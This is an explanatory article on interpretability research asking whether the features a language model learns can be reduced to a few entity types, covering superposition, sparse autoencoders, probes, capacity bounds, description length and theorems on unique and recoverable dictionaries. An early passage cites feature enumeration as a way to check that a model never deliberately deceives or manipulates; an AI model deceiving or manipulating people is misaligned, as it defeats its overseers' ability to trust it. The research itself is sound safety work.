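# Can the features a neural network learns be reduced to a small set of entity types?

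## What is being counted, and how coverage is measured

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers, each of which computes a list of numbers called an *activation*. A language model predicts the next word or word fragment (a *token*) of a text, so its activation at any point must contain the information the prediction depends on, such as that the passage is in French, that it concerns a bridge, or that a bracket is still open. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how trained networks work inside, call such properties *features* and try to break activations down into them.

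A library catalogue or database can file millions of entries under a few entity types, such as person, place, organisation and event. A neural network's features might reduce to a similarly short list, or every shortening of the list might make the network predict less accurately.

Part of the interest in listing a model's features is practical. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) wanted grounds for confidence that a model will never deliberately deceive or manipulate, and they thought enumerating all of its features was a promising way to get that confidence. A complete list would let an inspector look for dangerous content, including dangers nobody had thought to test for. They cautioned that a model that represents the world will also represent deceit, so finding a deception feature proves little, and it would be more useful to show that such features take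 no part in particular computations.

Whether people can inspect the list themselves depends on its length. A small team could carefully read a few hundred types. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) extracted up to 34 million candidate features from one layer of Anthropic's commercial language model Claude 3 Sonnet, and about 12 million of them fired at least once in a sample of ten million tokens. One person spending a minute on each of those 12 million would need 200,000 hours, or about a hundred working years. Only machines could inspect a list that long, and the inspection would be as reliable as those machines. Templeton and colleagues had language models describe and rate samples of the candidates, and left exploring the full set as an open problem.

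### Activations as sums of directions

An activation of *m* numbers is a point in a space of *m* dimensions. A direction in that space is a fixed pattern of numbers, which an activation can contain to a greater or lesser degree. According to the *linear representation hypothesis*, each feature has a direction of its own, and the activation is the sum of these directions, each weighted by how strongly its feature is present. In the notation of Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*:

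$$h(x) \approx \rho_1(x)\,w_1 + \rho_2(x)\,w_2 + \dots + \rho_d(x)\,w_d$$

Here *h(x)* is the activation for input *x*, *w<sub>j</sub>* is the direction of feature *j*, and *ρ<sub>j</sub>(x)* is the strength of that feature in the input, which is zero when the feature is absent. Only the step from feature strengths to activation is linear. The network may need a complicated calculation to establish that a remark is sarcastic, but it adds the result to the activation as a multiple of one direction.

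The linear representation hypothesis owes much of its appeal to arithmetic with word vectors, the lists of numbers that language models assign to words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result near "queen". But this kind of arithmetic is less reliable than the example suggests. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) note that one well-known set of word vectors solved 75% of the analogies in one test but under 30% in a larger one. They distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, that all features are directions, from a weak version, that some are. Counterexamples to the strong version include language models that represent the days of the week in a circle. The weak version is hard to refute because almost any result is compatible with it. Lee and colleagues therefore accept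 claims about linear representation only for a specified model, layer, dataset and definition of the feature. A count of directions needs the same qualification, and it will misdescribe any feature that is not a direction.

### Superposition

A space of *m* dimensions has at most *m* mutually perpendicular directions. If features needed perpendicular directions, a layer of width *m* could represent at most *m* features. Networks can represent more by using directions that are not perpendicular. This is called *superposition*.

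Shi and colleagues show how this works in two dimensions. They place three directions of length 1 in a plane, 120° apart, one for each feature. If only the first feature is present, with strength 2, the activation lies two units along the first direction. Projecting the activation onto each direction to read the features back gives 2, −1 and −1. The two negative numbers are *interference*, produced by the overlap between directions. A ReLU, a standard network operation that replaces negative numbers with zero, removes them and leaves 2, 0 and 0. These are the correct strengths, so in this case two dimensions hold three features without loss.

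The same procedure is less accurate when features occur together. If the first two are both present at strength 1, it gives ½, ½ and 0, which identifies the correct features but halves their strength. If all three are present equally, their feature vectors cancel and the activation is zero, so no method of reading it could distinguish this input from one with no features.

Superposition is therefore useful when features are rare enough that they seldom occur together. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were common, the networks stored only the two most important, at right angles, but as the features became rare, the networks stored more than two, in directions that overlapped. Many features of language are very rare, since any one person, town or chemical compound is mentioned in a tiny fraction of all text.

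Counting a layer's neurons (the individual numbers in its activation) does not tell us how many features it has. A layer can have more features than neurons, and a single neuron can respond to several unrelated things. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

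### Dictionaries and probes

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. It rebuilds each activation from a few units out of a large stock. The units are called *latents*, and the stock is the dictionary. In the version that Templeton and colleagues used, an encoder first gives every latent *i* a strength:

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(W^{\mathrm{enc}}_{i}\cdot x + b^{\mathrm{enc}}_i\right)$$

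In this formula *x* is the activation itself. The product measures how far the activation extends along a pattern learned for that latent, the bias *b* shifts the level it has to reach, and the ReLU sets everything below that level to zero. A decoder then builds an approximation of the activation:

$$\hat{x} = b^{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(x)\,W^{\mathrm{dec}}_{i}$$

Each active latent adds its own direction, scaled by its strength, to a constant baseline. This is the sum from the linear representation hypothesis again, with learned latents in the place of true features. Training adjusts all these quantities to make the following as small as possible, on average over many activations:

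$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i(x)\,\lVert W^{\mathrm{dec}}_{i}\rVert$$

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second penalizes each active latent in proportion to its strength, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. The penalty also multiplies each strength by the length of the latent's direction. Otherwise, training could halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by halving every strength and doubling the length of every direction.

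When latents outnumber dimensions, infinitely many combinations of them can reconstruct the same activation. Bricken and colleagues explain that only the sparsity requirement makes it possible to choose among them. The penalty that enforces sparsity also pushes the strengths of the useful latents below their proper values. Some later designs drop the penalty and instead keep a fixed number of the highest-scoring latents.

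The researcher chooses the size of the dictionary before training it. Bricken and colleagues fitted dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents to the same layer of 512 neurons. The number of latents therefore depends partly on the researcher's choice, and Shi and colleagues distinguish it from the unknown number of features in the network.

A *probe* tests for a category that the researcher chooses in advance. The researcher labels inputs by category, such as whether a passage mentions a city, and trains a simple classifier, usually a weighted sum with a cut-off, to predict the label from the activation. High accuracy on new inputs shows that the property can be read from the activation. The choice of category can decide the result. Lee and colleagues describe a network trained on records of the board game Othello. Probes trained to distinguish black discs from white reached 62–75% accuracy,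 while probes trained to distinguish the current player's discs from the opponent's reached 99%.

A probe can read a property that the network doesn't use, because even networks with random, untrained weights make many properties readable. It can also fail to read a property that is present. Suppose a network stores two independent features in a single number by adding one and subtracting the other. If each feature is present on 1% of inputs, a probe with a ReLU recovers about 99% of the variation in each, while the best linear probe recovers half. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) makes the general point that a network may represent a feature linearly even when a linear probe can't read it back.

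### Two meanings of "few"

Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. In all three, fewer than 300 latents were active on the average token, which in the largest dictionary is fewer than one in a hundred thousand. A typical token is therefore described by a small number of latents drawn from a very large dictionary.

Papers usually report the number of active features as *L0*. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) defines it as the average number of features active on a given input. The total number of features is the dictionary size, perhaps minus the latents that never fire, which made up about 65% of the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet. A compact ontology requires this total to be small, so a low L0 is not evidence for one.

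Reducing the total number of latents can increase the number active on each input. If there were 50 nationalities and 40 kinds of building, a dictionary with a latent for each would need 90 latents and use two of them to describe a French cathedral. A dictionary with a latent for every combination would need 2,000 but use only one. SAE training can favour the second dictionary because it penalises active latents but not dictionary size. Description length, the number of bits needed to state which latents are active and how strongly, is one way to account for both.

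### Entities, types and other features

A latent may stand for many sorts of thing. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, list individual entities such as Mount Everest, kinds such as mammal, abstract entities such as justice, and properties such as sharpness. They also include features involved in producing text, such as one for refusing to answer.

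The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet contain the same mixture. Some latents represent individuals, such as Abraham Lincoln, Rwanda and the Golden Gate Bridge, and some represent types, such as transit infrastructure or monuments and popular tourist attractions. Others represent neither, and fire on elements of program syntax, expressions of sadness, or a given position in a list regardless of its contents. The total of 34 million latents is therefore a poor guide to the number of entity types.

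The number of latents can overstate how many types there are and understate how much information the model has. All the latents for countries fall under one type. In a larger dictionary, several narrow latents often replace one broad latent (*feature splitting*), which can raise the count without adding any type. The model may also have information that no single latent represents. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, yet Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary. Some of the rest may need an even larger dictionary. Others may be represented by a combination of latents. For example, they point out that a latent for large cities that are not capitals and a latent for places in New York state would together pick out New York City.

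Telling whether a latent stands for an individual or a type also requires testing. As Beckmann and Queloz note, a latent that fires on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge might be a latent for bridges or for famous landmarks. To show that it stands for that one bridge, one has to check that it fires weakly or not at all on other bridges and landmarks. Templeton and colleagues had another model, Claude 3 Opus, grade passages from 0 to 3 for how well they matched a proposed description, and found that the bridge latent's strongest responses were specific to that bridge.

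A few headings, such as people, places and code, can replace the features only if the network predicts nearly as well using the headings alone. That is a demanding requirement, because continuing a sentence about Lincoln's childhood depends on more than the subject being a person, or even a president. Sorting the latents under such headings afterwards would be easy, but unless the headings met this requirement, they would only be the researchers' own classification.

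### Measures of coverage

Whether a shortened list is good enough depends on what it is supposed to preserve. The most direct measure, *variance explained*, compares activations with their reconstructions. *Aligned Training* (2026) defines it as

$$1-\frac{\text{average of } \lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2}{\text{average of } \lVert x-\mu\rVert^2}$$

where *μ* is the average activation. Perfect reconstruction scores 1, and guessing the average every time scores 0. The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet scored at least 0.65. The weakness of the measure is that it gives most weight to the directions in which activations vary most, and these may matter little to the output. Shi and colleagues report a case in which an ordinary SAE devoted 593 latents to the neighbourhood of one such direction. After the first token, scrambling that direction barely changed the model's predictions. An SAE trained to preserve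 the model's output as well as its later activations spent two latents on it.

*Loss recovered* measures the effect on prediction. A language model's loss is low when it gives high probability to the token that actually comes next; more exactly, it is the average of the negative logarithm of that probability. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) sets out the procedure. Run the model as it is and record the loss. Run it again on the same text with the activation at one layer replaced by zeros, and a third time with the activation replaced by the SAE's reconstruction. Then

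$$\text{loss recovered}=\frac{L_{\text{zeroed}}-L_{\text{reconstruction}}}{L_{\text{zeroed}}-L_{\text{intact}}}$$

Suppose the intact model has a loss of 3.0, the model with the zeroed layer has a loss of 8.0, and the model with the reconstruction has a loss of 3.4. Loss recovered is then (8.0 − 3.4) / (8.0 − 3.0) = 0.92.

That 92% makes the reconstruction look better than it is. A rise in loss of 0.4 means that the probability given to the correct token falls, on a geometric average, by about a third. The score also depends heavily on how much damage zeroing the layer does. If zeroing had raised the loss only to 5.0, the same reconstruction would have scored 80%. Zeroing a whole layer usually does severe damage, so almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports a score of 98.2% for a dictionary of 16 million latents, but only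 for completeness. Its preferred measure is the amount of computation needed to train a language model from scratch to the loss that remains after the replacement.

The rise in loss can be reported without choosing a baseline. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports it for nine openly available models, with values from 0.080 for Gemma-2-9B to 0.238 for Pythia-6.9B. These are equivalent to reductions of about 8% and 21% in the probability of the correct token. The figures measure only reconstruction. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for comparing SAEs, treats a good balance between the number of active features and fidelity as necessary but not sufficient, since small gains need not give better representations.

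For a small set of features chosen for one task, *task accuracy* is often a more relevant measure. It is the share of questions the model still answers correctly when only those features are kept. The accuracy expected from random guessing should be subtracted first. If accuracy on two-way questions falls from 90% to 80% (again invented figures), the model has kept eight ninths of its correct answers but only three quarters of its advantage over guessing.

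Probes and single latents can also serve as detectors of a named category, and here the usual score is *F1*. It combines precision *P*, the share of the detector's alarms that are correct, with recall *R*, the share of true cases that it catches:

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

F1 is low when either precision or recall is low, so it is sensitive to the difference between an individual and a type. Suppose a latent fires on every mention of Paris and nothing else, in a collection where Paris makes up 2% of all mentions of cities. Its F1 is 1 as a detector of Paris but only about 0.04 as a detector of cities, because it has perfect precision but a recall of 0.02. A dictionary of such latents could hold a lot of information about cities and still have no single latent that detects cities well.

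Results from a network trained on chess games suggest that measured coverage can depend heavily on the test used. Shi and colleagues report that the best dictionaries scored 0.48 when single latents had to classify properties of the board, and 0.85 when several high-precision latents could combine to reconstruct the position. Linear probes on the same network's activations scored 0.98 on both tests, so most of the information the dictionaries missed could be read from the activations.

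## Mathematical arguments about how small the set can be

Llama 2 7B, an openly available language model from Meta, computes activations of 4,096 numbers. Because of superposition, a layer can hold more than 4,096 features. The maximum depends on how many are present at once and how the network reads them.

### Capacity

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* proves bounds for features that a network both stores and reads linearly. Suppose a layer of width *d* stores *m* features, at most *k* of them present on any input, each with a strength between −1 and 1. A linear probe for each feature has to recover its strength to within an error *ε*, whichever *k* features are present. Leaving out constants that depend on *ε*, the bounds are

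$$d \approx k^2\log m \ \text{ is enough},\qquad d \approx \frac{k^2}{\log k}\,\log\frac{m}{k}\ \text{ is necessary}$$

The proof that the larger width is enough uses random directions. Each entry of a direction is +1/√*d* or −1/√*d*, chosen by a coin flip. Every direction then has length 1, and any two are usually close to perpendicular. If no two overlap by more than *ε/k*, *k* features present together interfere by a total of at most *ε*. The proof shows that at least about exp(*dε*²/4*k*²) such directions exist. An error of 0.5 is about the largest that still allows an absent feature to be distinguished from one at full strength. With that error and a width of 4,096, the formula gives about 2 trillion features if three can be present at once, 28,000 if five can, and 13 if ten can.

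The last figure is lower than the 4,096 features that perpendicular directions would allow, so these numbers are guaranteed minimums, not upper limits. But the lower bound shows that capacity does depend sharply on *k*. If the layer is too narrow, every large enough group of features contains a pair in which one feature's probe responds to the other by more than *ε/k*. A theorem about graphs then implies that some probe responds this strongly to at least 2*k* other features. At least *k* of those responses have the same sign, so an input containing exactly *k* such features shifts the probe's output from its correct value by more than *ε*. Adding a threshold and a non-linear step to the probes doesn't raise the capacity significantly.

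If the decoder can use any calculation, the width needed is only about *k* log(*m/k*), where *m* is the number of features and *k* is the number present at once. For a million features with ten present at once, this gives about 115 dimensions, compared with about 1,400 for linear reading, ignoring constants in both cases. Both bounds cover the worst possible combination of features. On most inputs, interference between features partly cancels because some of it is positive and some negative, so a network that tolerates occasional errors could hold more features.

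Guha (2026), in *Representational Capacity*, estimates how many near-perpendicular directions particular models can have. The estimate depends on a tolerance for how far from perpendicular two unrelated directions may be. To set it, Guha computes the cosine similarity (0 for perpendicular directions, 1 for identical ones) of every pair of a model's token vectors and takes the value two standard deviations above the average. For Llama 2 7B, this is 0.0645. At that tolerance, the standard formula for random directions gives only about 8 directions, or 277 after Guha fitted its constant to simulations, both far fewer than the 32,000 tokens in the model's vocabulary. Guha then used optimisation to push sets of up to 32,000 vectors as far apart as possible and fitted a new formula to the results, which gives about 40 million near-perpendicular directions for Llama 2 7B.

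This number is much less certain than it looks, because it is extrapolated to sets more than a thousand times larger than any Guha built. A simpler version of the formula, which fits the same data nearly as well, gives about 2.2 billion. The comparison with the vocabulary is also uneven. The formula describes sets in which no pair exceeds the tolerance, but some pairs of tokens do, and Guha treats those pairs as meaningfully related. Guha calls the absolute values unreliable and recommends using them only to compare models.

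Linear probes can read features separately even when the features' directions are not nearly perpendicular. A probe that reads "cat" separately from "happy" has to be perpendicular to the direction of "happy", but the two features' directions can overlap. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* constructs an arrangement in which all the features' directions are nearly parallel and linear probes still separate them. This requires vectors longer than 1. If all directions and probes have lengths close to 1, the features' directions must be nearly perpendicular.

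Both calculations show that the width of a layer doesn't force the list to be short, but they don't show that the list is long. A layer with room for 40 million directions might use 300 of them, and Guha also distinguishes between what the geometry allows and what a model has learned. Deciding between a short and a long description requires some way of penalizing length.

### Counting bits

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, treat an SAE as a code for sending activations to another person. For each token, the sender states which latents are active and how strongly, and the receiver uses the decoder to rebuild the activation. If *D* is the dictionary size and *B* the number of bits for each active value, the description length is at most about

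$$L_0\,(B+\log_2 D)$$

since naming one latent out of *D* takes log₂ *D* bits. The formula charges for both kinds of "few". A larger dictionary makes each active latent more expensive to name, though only slowly: doubling *D* adds one bit per active latent.

Ayonrinde and colleagues' main example is one layer of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, with activations of 768 numbers. An openly available SAE for this layer has 25,000 latents, with 65 active on the average token. Each active latent takes 7 bits for its value and 14.6 to identify it, so describing a token takes about 1,405 bits. Sending the 768 numbers directly, also at 7 bits each, takes 5,376. The opposite extreme is a dictionary with a separate entry for each of the 50,257<sup>128</sup> possible inputs of 128 tokens. Only one entry is ever active, but identifying it takes 1,999 bits. The paper gives the total as 13,993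 bits, which is 7 × 1,999. Its formula adds the bits for the value to the bits for identifying the entry, so the total should be 2,006. With this correction, the SAE description is still the shortest of the three, but the raw activations become the longest. The comparison also favours the SAE somewhat, because it reproduces only 93% of the variance and the other two descriptions are exact.

Under the same formula, if 250 types replaced the 25,000 latents, each active type would take about 15 bits instead of 21.6. The shorter list would save bits as long as it reached the same accuracy with no more than 93 active types per token, an increase of less than half over the current active count. It is doubtful that 250 types could reach that accuracy, since 250 directions span at most 250 of the layer's 768 dimensions.

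This form of description length leaves out the dictionary, although the receiver needs the decoder, which for this SAE takes about 134 million bits if every number takes 7 bits. Ayonrinde and colleagues neglect this because the decoder is sent only once. It takes as many bits as describing about 96,000 tokens, which becomes insignificant over a large enough body of text. But a person has to learn what 25,000 latents mean, and that may take more effort than anything else. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) extends description length to whole models, with separate measures for how many bits the parts take to describe and how hard they are to understand. Under this approach, a shorter description can be a worse explanation if its parts are harder to understand.

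Ayonrinde and colleagues tested the idea on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They trained SAEs with various sizes and numbers of active latents, kept those that reached the same reconstruction error, and computed the description length of each. Very wide dictionaries with few active latents learned almost complete digits, similar to particular images in the dataset. Dictionaries with many active latents learned small fragments. The SAE with the shortest description length lay between these extremes, and its latents were pen strokes that could appear in several digits.

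This is encouraging for a compact ontology, because the best code was made of reusable parts. But handwritten digits are a much simpler domain than language, and the experiment compressed images instead of a language model's activations. The strokes are also parts, not types, so the result doesn't imply that the shortest code for text would be made of types such as city or scientist.

### When a combination or a type earns its place

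Suppose a network has features *A* and *B* that sometimes occur together. A dictionary could have one latent for each, or it could have three latents that are never active together: *A* alone, *B* alone, and "*A* and *B*". Both dictionaries reconstruct the activations equally well. Optimising for sparsity alone would always favour the second, just as it favours a latent for every combination of nationality and building.

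Description length can give a different answer. If a latent is active with probability *p*, stating whether it is on takes on average

$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. Ayonrinde and colleagues add these costs up latent by latent, since they want each latent to be understandable without reference to the others. Let *A* and *B* each be present on 10% of inputs. Two latents cost 2 × *H*(0.1) = 0.94 bits, however often the features coincide. If they coincide on 1% of inputs, as independent features would, the three latents cost 2 × *H*(0.09) + *H*(0.01) = 0.95 bits, slightly more. If they coincide on 8%, the cost is 2 × *H*(0.02) + *H*(0.08) = 0.69 bits, and the combination is well worth its entry. The balance tips at an overlap of about 2.5%. With these frequencies, then, a pair of features deserves a latent of its own once it occurs about two and a half times as often as chance would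 produce.

Many combinations in language easily pass this test. "French" and "cathedral" probably occur together more often than chance would predict, as do "president" and "nineteenth century". Bit-counting therefore limits how much the dictionary grows, but doesn't stop it at general categories.

A type and its members are a special case, because the member never appears without the type. Every bird is an animal. The usual SAE solution is to have one latent for birds and another for animals that are not birds, so that only one is active at a time. Ayonrinde and colleagues consider an alternative code, which first states whether an animal is present and, only if one is, whether it is a bird. The costs are

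$$H(p_{\text{animal}}-p_{\text{bird}})+H(p_{\text{bird}})\quad\text{and}\quad H(p_{\text{animal}})+p_{\text{animal}}\,H\!\left(\frac{p_{\text{bird}}}{p_{\text{animal}}}\right)$$

If animals appear on 20% of inputs and birds on 10%, separate latents for birds and other animals use 0.94 bits, while the hierarchical code uses 0.92. The hierarchical code is always shorter because it uses no bits on birds when there are no animals. But it also has a higher average active count, 0.3 instead of 0.2, so a method that rewards only sparsity would favor the separate latents. Minimizing description length and maximizing sparsity therefore give different answers here about whether the dictionary should include a general type. An ordinary SAE may lack a latent for "animal" even if the network represents animals as a type.

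### A unique efficient dictionary

So far, the choice between dictionaries has depended on what one penalizes. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) argues that there is much less choice under certain conditions. Peng and colleagues assume that every activation is exactly a sum of *M* feature directions, with at most *K* features present on any input and no negative strengths. They call these features *atoms*. They also assume that the directions are distinct enough that no activation has two different descriptions using *K* atoms or fewer.

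Their uniqueness theorem needs one more condition, which they call *richness*. For every choice of *K* atoms, there must be inputs containing exactly those atoms, with strengths varied enough to fill out the whole *K*-dimensional space. Suppose that another dictionary, with directions that are distinct in the same sense, also reproduces every activation exactly. Then:

- However large it is, it can't get by with fewer than *K* active features on every input.
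- If it has the same size *M* and the same maximum *K*, it is the atomic dictionary, apart from the order of the entries.
- If it has fewer than *M* entries, it must use at least 2*K* of them on some input.

The proof matches entries of the two dictionaries. Richness implies that any *K* atoms can all be built from a single group of entries in the rival dictionary, no larger than the rival's maximum active count. The proof then links each atom to the rival entries needed to build it. Peng and colleagues show that if this maximum is below 2*K*, there are enough links to pair every atom with a different entry, so the rival has at least *M* entries. They used AI to prove the final versions of their theorems, reviewed and edited the proofs themselves, and published computer-checked versions of the theoretical results.

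The earlier example of 50 nationalities and 40 kinds of building shows how the theorem works and how little we may learn from it about types. Suppose every input mentions one building of one nationality, and the two parts always have the same strength. A dictionary of all 2,000 combinations needs one active entry per input and satisfies the conditions with *K* = 1, so the combinations are the atoms by this definition. A dictionary of the 90 separate nationalities and buildings is smaller but needs two active entries per input instead of one, exactly the doubling that the theorem requires. The 90 general features fail the richness condition, since no building is both wholly French and wholly German, but they are what most people would want in an ontology.

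When *K* is larger, doubling it adds more to the description length. If the active count for the GPT-2 dictionary rose from 65 to 130 on every token, the description would get longer unless the new dictionary had fewer than 14 entries, which is impossible if 130 are active. But the theorem requires the doubling only on *some* input. Leaving out an atom that appears once in a million tokens might double the active count on those tokens and change nothing elsewhere. The average increase, which matters for coverage, could be very small.

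Peng and colleagues also give a new proof of an earlier theorem by Sitharam, Tarifi and Wang, which sets a stronger bound for typical arrangements of directions. If an exact dictionary has *M′* entries, more than the width *d* of the layer, then for almost every choice of the atoms' directions its maximum active count is at least

$$1+(d-1)\,\frac{M-M'}{M}$$

For a layer of width 4,096 and a dictionary of a million atoms, removing 1% of the atoms means that some input needs at least 42 active atoms, and removing 10% means that some input needs at least 411. If descriptions must also be unambiguous, the bound implies that an exact dictionary of this kind must keep more than half of its atoms. A million atoms therefore could not be reduced to a few thousand broader features that still reproduce every activation exactly, unless the dictionary shrank to the width of the layer or below, where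 descriptions are no longer much sparser than the raw activation.

The theorem's "almost every" covers directions in general position, as if drawn at random, but excludes the case that matters most for types. In the building example, the 2,000 directions are sums of 90 components, which random drawing would essentially never produce. If trained networks build "Paris" partly from a shared direction for cities, their features are also far from random, and this bound need not apply.

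### Which features a small dictionary recovers

Most SAEs have fewer dictionary entries than there are features to recover, and they reproduce activations only approximately. Peng and colleagues prove a second result for this case, the *recovery principle*. They prove that, under suitable conditions, a dictionary that is too small still learns individual atoms, starting with the most common.

They explain the idea with a vocabulary game. Suppose you see a tree beside a sidewalk every morning and may use only a few words. You might invent the word "sidewalktree", which removes one word from your vocabulary and one from each description. If you later see a tree on its own, you need another word, "nosidewalk", to call it a "nosidewalk sidewalktree". You now have two words, as many as if you had chosen "tree" and "sidewalk", and your description of the lone tree is longer. "Tree" and "sidewalk"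 are the better words as long as trees and sidewalks sometimes appear apart.

The theorem assumes that whenever one atom is present in the data, any other given atom is absent with at least some fixed probability. It also assumes that the atoms' strengths vary over their whole range. Under these assumptions, a dictionary that accurately rebuilds inputs made from a particular group of *K* atoms must have a group of *K* latents that spans nearly the same space. Comparing overlapping groups then isolates single atoms. For example, if one group of latents covers "tree" and "sidewalk" and another covers "tree" and "dog", the latent they share must represent the tree.

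Which atoms the theorem covers depends on the *tail mass*. Rank the atoms by how often they occur, and let *p<sub>i</sub>* be the share of inputs on which atom *i* is present. The tail mass beyond the *m* most common atoms is

$$T(m)=p_{m+1}+p_{m+2}+\dots+p_M$$

This is the average number of atoms per input that a list of the *m* most common would miss. A dictionary of *m* latents is certain to recover atom *i* if

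$$p_i\ge C\,T(m)$$

for a constant *C* that doesn't depend on the size of either dictionary. Recovery means that some latent has nearly the same direction as the atom, and that some latent, with a suitable cut-off, detects the atom with an F1 close to 1. Leaving out many rare atoms can prevent recovery just as leaving out a few common ones can, because together they account for a large part of what the dictionary fails to explain.

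How much the theorem guarantees depends heavily on how quickly frequency falls with rank. In an example with a million atoms, one present on each input, the dictionary has 300 latents. If an atom's frequency is proportional to one divided by its rank, roughly as for words in a text, the 300 most common atoms cover 44% of inputs, leaving a tail mass of 56%. The most common atom occurs on only 7% of inputs, so the theorem guarantees nothing unless *C* is below about 0.12. If frequency falls with the square of the rank, the 300 most common atoms cover 99.8% of inputs, but if *C* were 1, the theorem would still guarantee recovery of only the 17 most common atoms.

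The guarantee is weak even when the frequencies are favourable. For a power law with exponent *α* above 1, the number of atoms it covers grows as *m*<sup>1−1/α</sup>, so the share of the dictionary it covers shrinks as *m* grows. Peng and colleagues report that dictionaries recovered a much larger fraction in simulations, so the bound is probably far from tight. In the example, a list of 300 could account for almost everything the network represents, on average, even though the theorem guarantees the recovery of few of its entries.

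The recovery principle also implies that dictionaries that differ in size or training text should share their common features. Peng and colleagues report such matches in SAEs for two models that turn each passage of text into a single vector.

### Types and their members

A type is present whenever any of its members is, so "city" must be at least as common as "Paris". This doesn't show that small dictionaries learn types first, because the recovery principle, as stated so far, only covers atoms that each sometimes appear without the other, and "Paris" never appears without "city".

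Peng and colleagues therefore prove a separate theorem for hierarchies. They consider *N* families of atoms, each with one parent and two children. The parent is present whenever a child is, exactly one child is present at a time, and the strengths of parent and child vary enough to distinguish them. A dictionary of *m* latents then recovers all three members of every family whose frequency exceeds a constant times the tail mass beyond the *m*/3 most common families. The number is *m*/3 because each family needs three latents. They say the result extends to families with more than two children.

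In this theorem, recovery refers only to when the latents are active. The directions of parent and child are ambiguous, because

$$z_{\text{pet}}\,a_{\text{pet}}+z_{\text{dog}}\,a_{\text{dog}}=(z_{\text{pet}}+\lambda z_{\text{dog}})\,a_{\text{pet}}+z_{\text{dog}}\,(a_{\text{dog}}-\lambda a_{\text{pet}})$$

for any *λ* of zero or more. Here *z* is a feature's strength and *a* its direction. Part of what makes a dog a dog can move into the strength of "pet" without changing the activation. Since dogs are always pets in this example, both versions of each latent are active on exactly the same inputs.

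A medium-sized dictionary could lack a latent for a type that both smaller and larger dictionaries contain. For example, a dictionary might have to represent "pet", "dog" and "cat". With one latent, the best choice is a blend that is active for all pets. With two, it is better to have one latent for "pet and dog" and another for "pet and cat", so no latent is active for pets in general. With three, the dictionary can represent each feature separately, and the latent for pets returns. On this account, the largest dictionary would contain both the types and their members, so it would provide an ontology, but not a compact one.

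### If the premises fail

The theorems assume that activations are *exactly* sums of atoms. The uniqueness theorem is especially fragile because it compares only dictionaries that make no errors. It doesn't cover a shorter list that loses a little accuracy, which is presumably what a compact ontology would be. The recovery principle allows the dictionary to make errors but still assumes that the activations are exact sums. If they also contain something that no small group of directions describes, a dictionary may use latents for that as well, and the theorem doesn't limit how many. The circles that language models use for the days of the week needn't be a counterexample to this assumption, because Peng and colleagues show that ordinary atoms can produce such curved shapes when their strengths are correlated.

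Sparsity could fail because a feature is present too often. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) works out what the best possible dictionary looks like for the usual training objective, which penalises the total strength of the active latents, in the case of a single quantity that varies along one line. When the penalty is small, the quantity gets one latent if it is at its minimum on more than half of inputs. Otherwise it gets two latents that point in opposite directions, so there are twice as many latents as features. Other researchers had already found such opposite pairs in SAEs for Google's openly available model Gemma 2.

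The researcher can also set the active count too low. If an input contains 100 atoms and the SAE can use only 30 latents, each latent has to combine several atoms. Peng and colleagues suspect this happened in the dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, where the latent for the Golden Gate Bridge lies close to those for Alcatraz and the Presidio, two other places in San Francisco. They take this as a sign that each latent includes the same atom for the area. If so, some of the millions of latents overlap in content, and a better-chosen active count would reduce the overlap but might not reduce the number of latents.

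Richness is the least realistic premise. A model with a limited input length and a finite vocabulary accepts only finitely many inputs. When *K* is 2 or more, finitely many points cannot fill out a *K*-dimensional space in the required sense, because finitely many lines always cover them. Strictly speaking, then, no such model satisfies the condition. Also, a million atoms taken ten at a time give about 3 × 10<sup>53</sup> combinations, most of which would make no sense in any text.

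Without richness, nothing prevents a very large dictionary from using fewer than *K* active latents. Dorrell's analysis shows that, as the dictionary grows, the objective favours giving a latent to each *ray* of data, meaning a line outwards from the baseline on which one or more activations lie. If no two activations share a ray, this is close to one latent per input, like the one-entry-per-input code for GPT-2. Adding latents would then keep dividing the data more finely, without any number of features emerging as the natural one. The recovery principle requires less than richness because not every combination has to occur. But it can't separate two atoms that always appear together, so what counts as one atom partly depends on the texts in the sample.

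The last premise is that training finds a dictionary whose error is within a constant factor of the lowest possible. Researchers can't check this directly because nobody knows the lowest possible error for a real model's activations. The best dictionary also depends on the training objective. Peng and colleagues fix the number of active latents and minimise the error. Many SAEs, including those for Claude 3 Sonnet, instead penalise the total strength of the latents' activations, and Dorrell reaches the opposite conclusion about types for these SAEs.

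If an input contains "dog" and "labrador", each with strength 1 and in perpendicular directions, two separate latents represent it with a total strength of 2. A single latent pointing halfway between them reconstructs the same activation with a strength of √2, about 1.41. A penalty on total strength therefore favours a labrador latent that already includes "dog", and a "dog" latent that is active only for other breeds. Dorrell proves more generally that an optimal dictionary never contains a latent that is active only when another one is, unless the two have identical directions. By contrast, a fixed limit on the number of active latents adds no penalty for a second latent within that limit.

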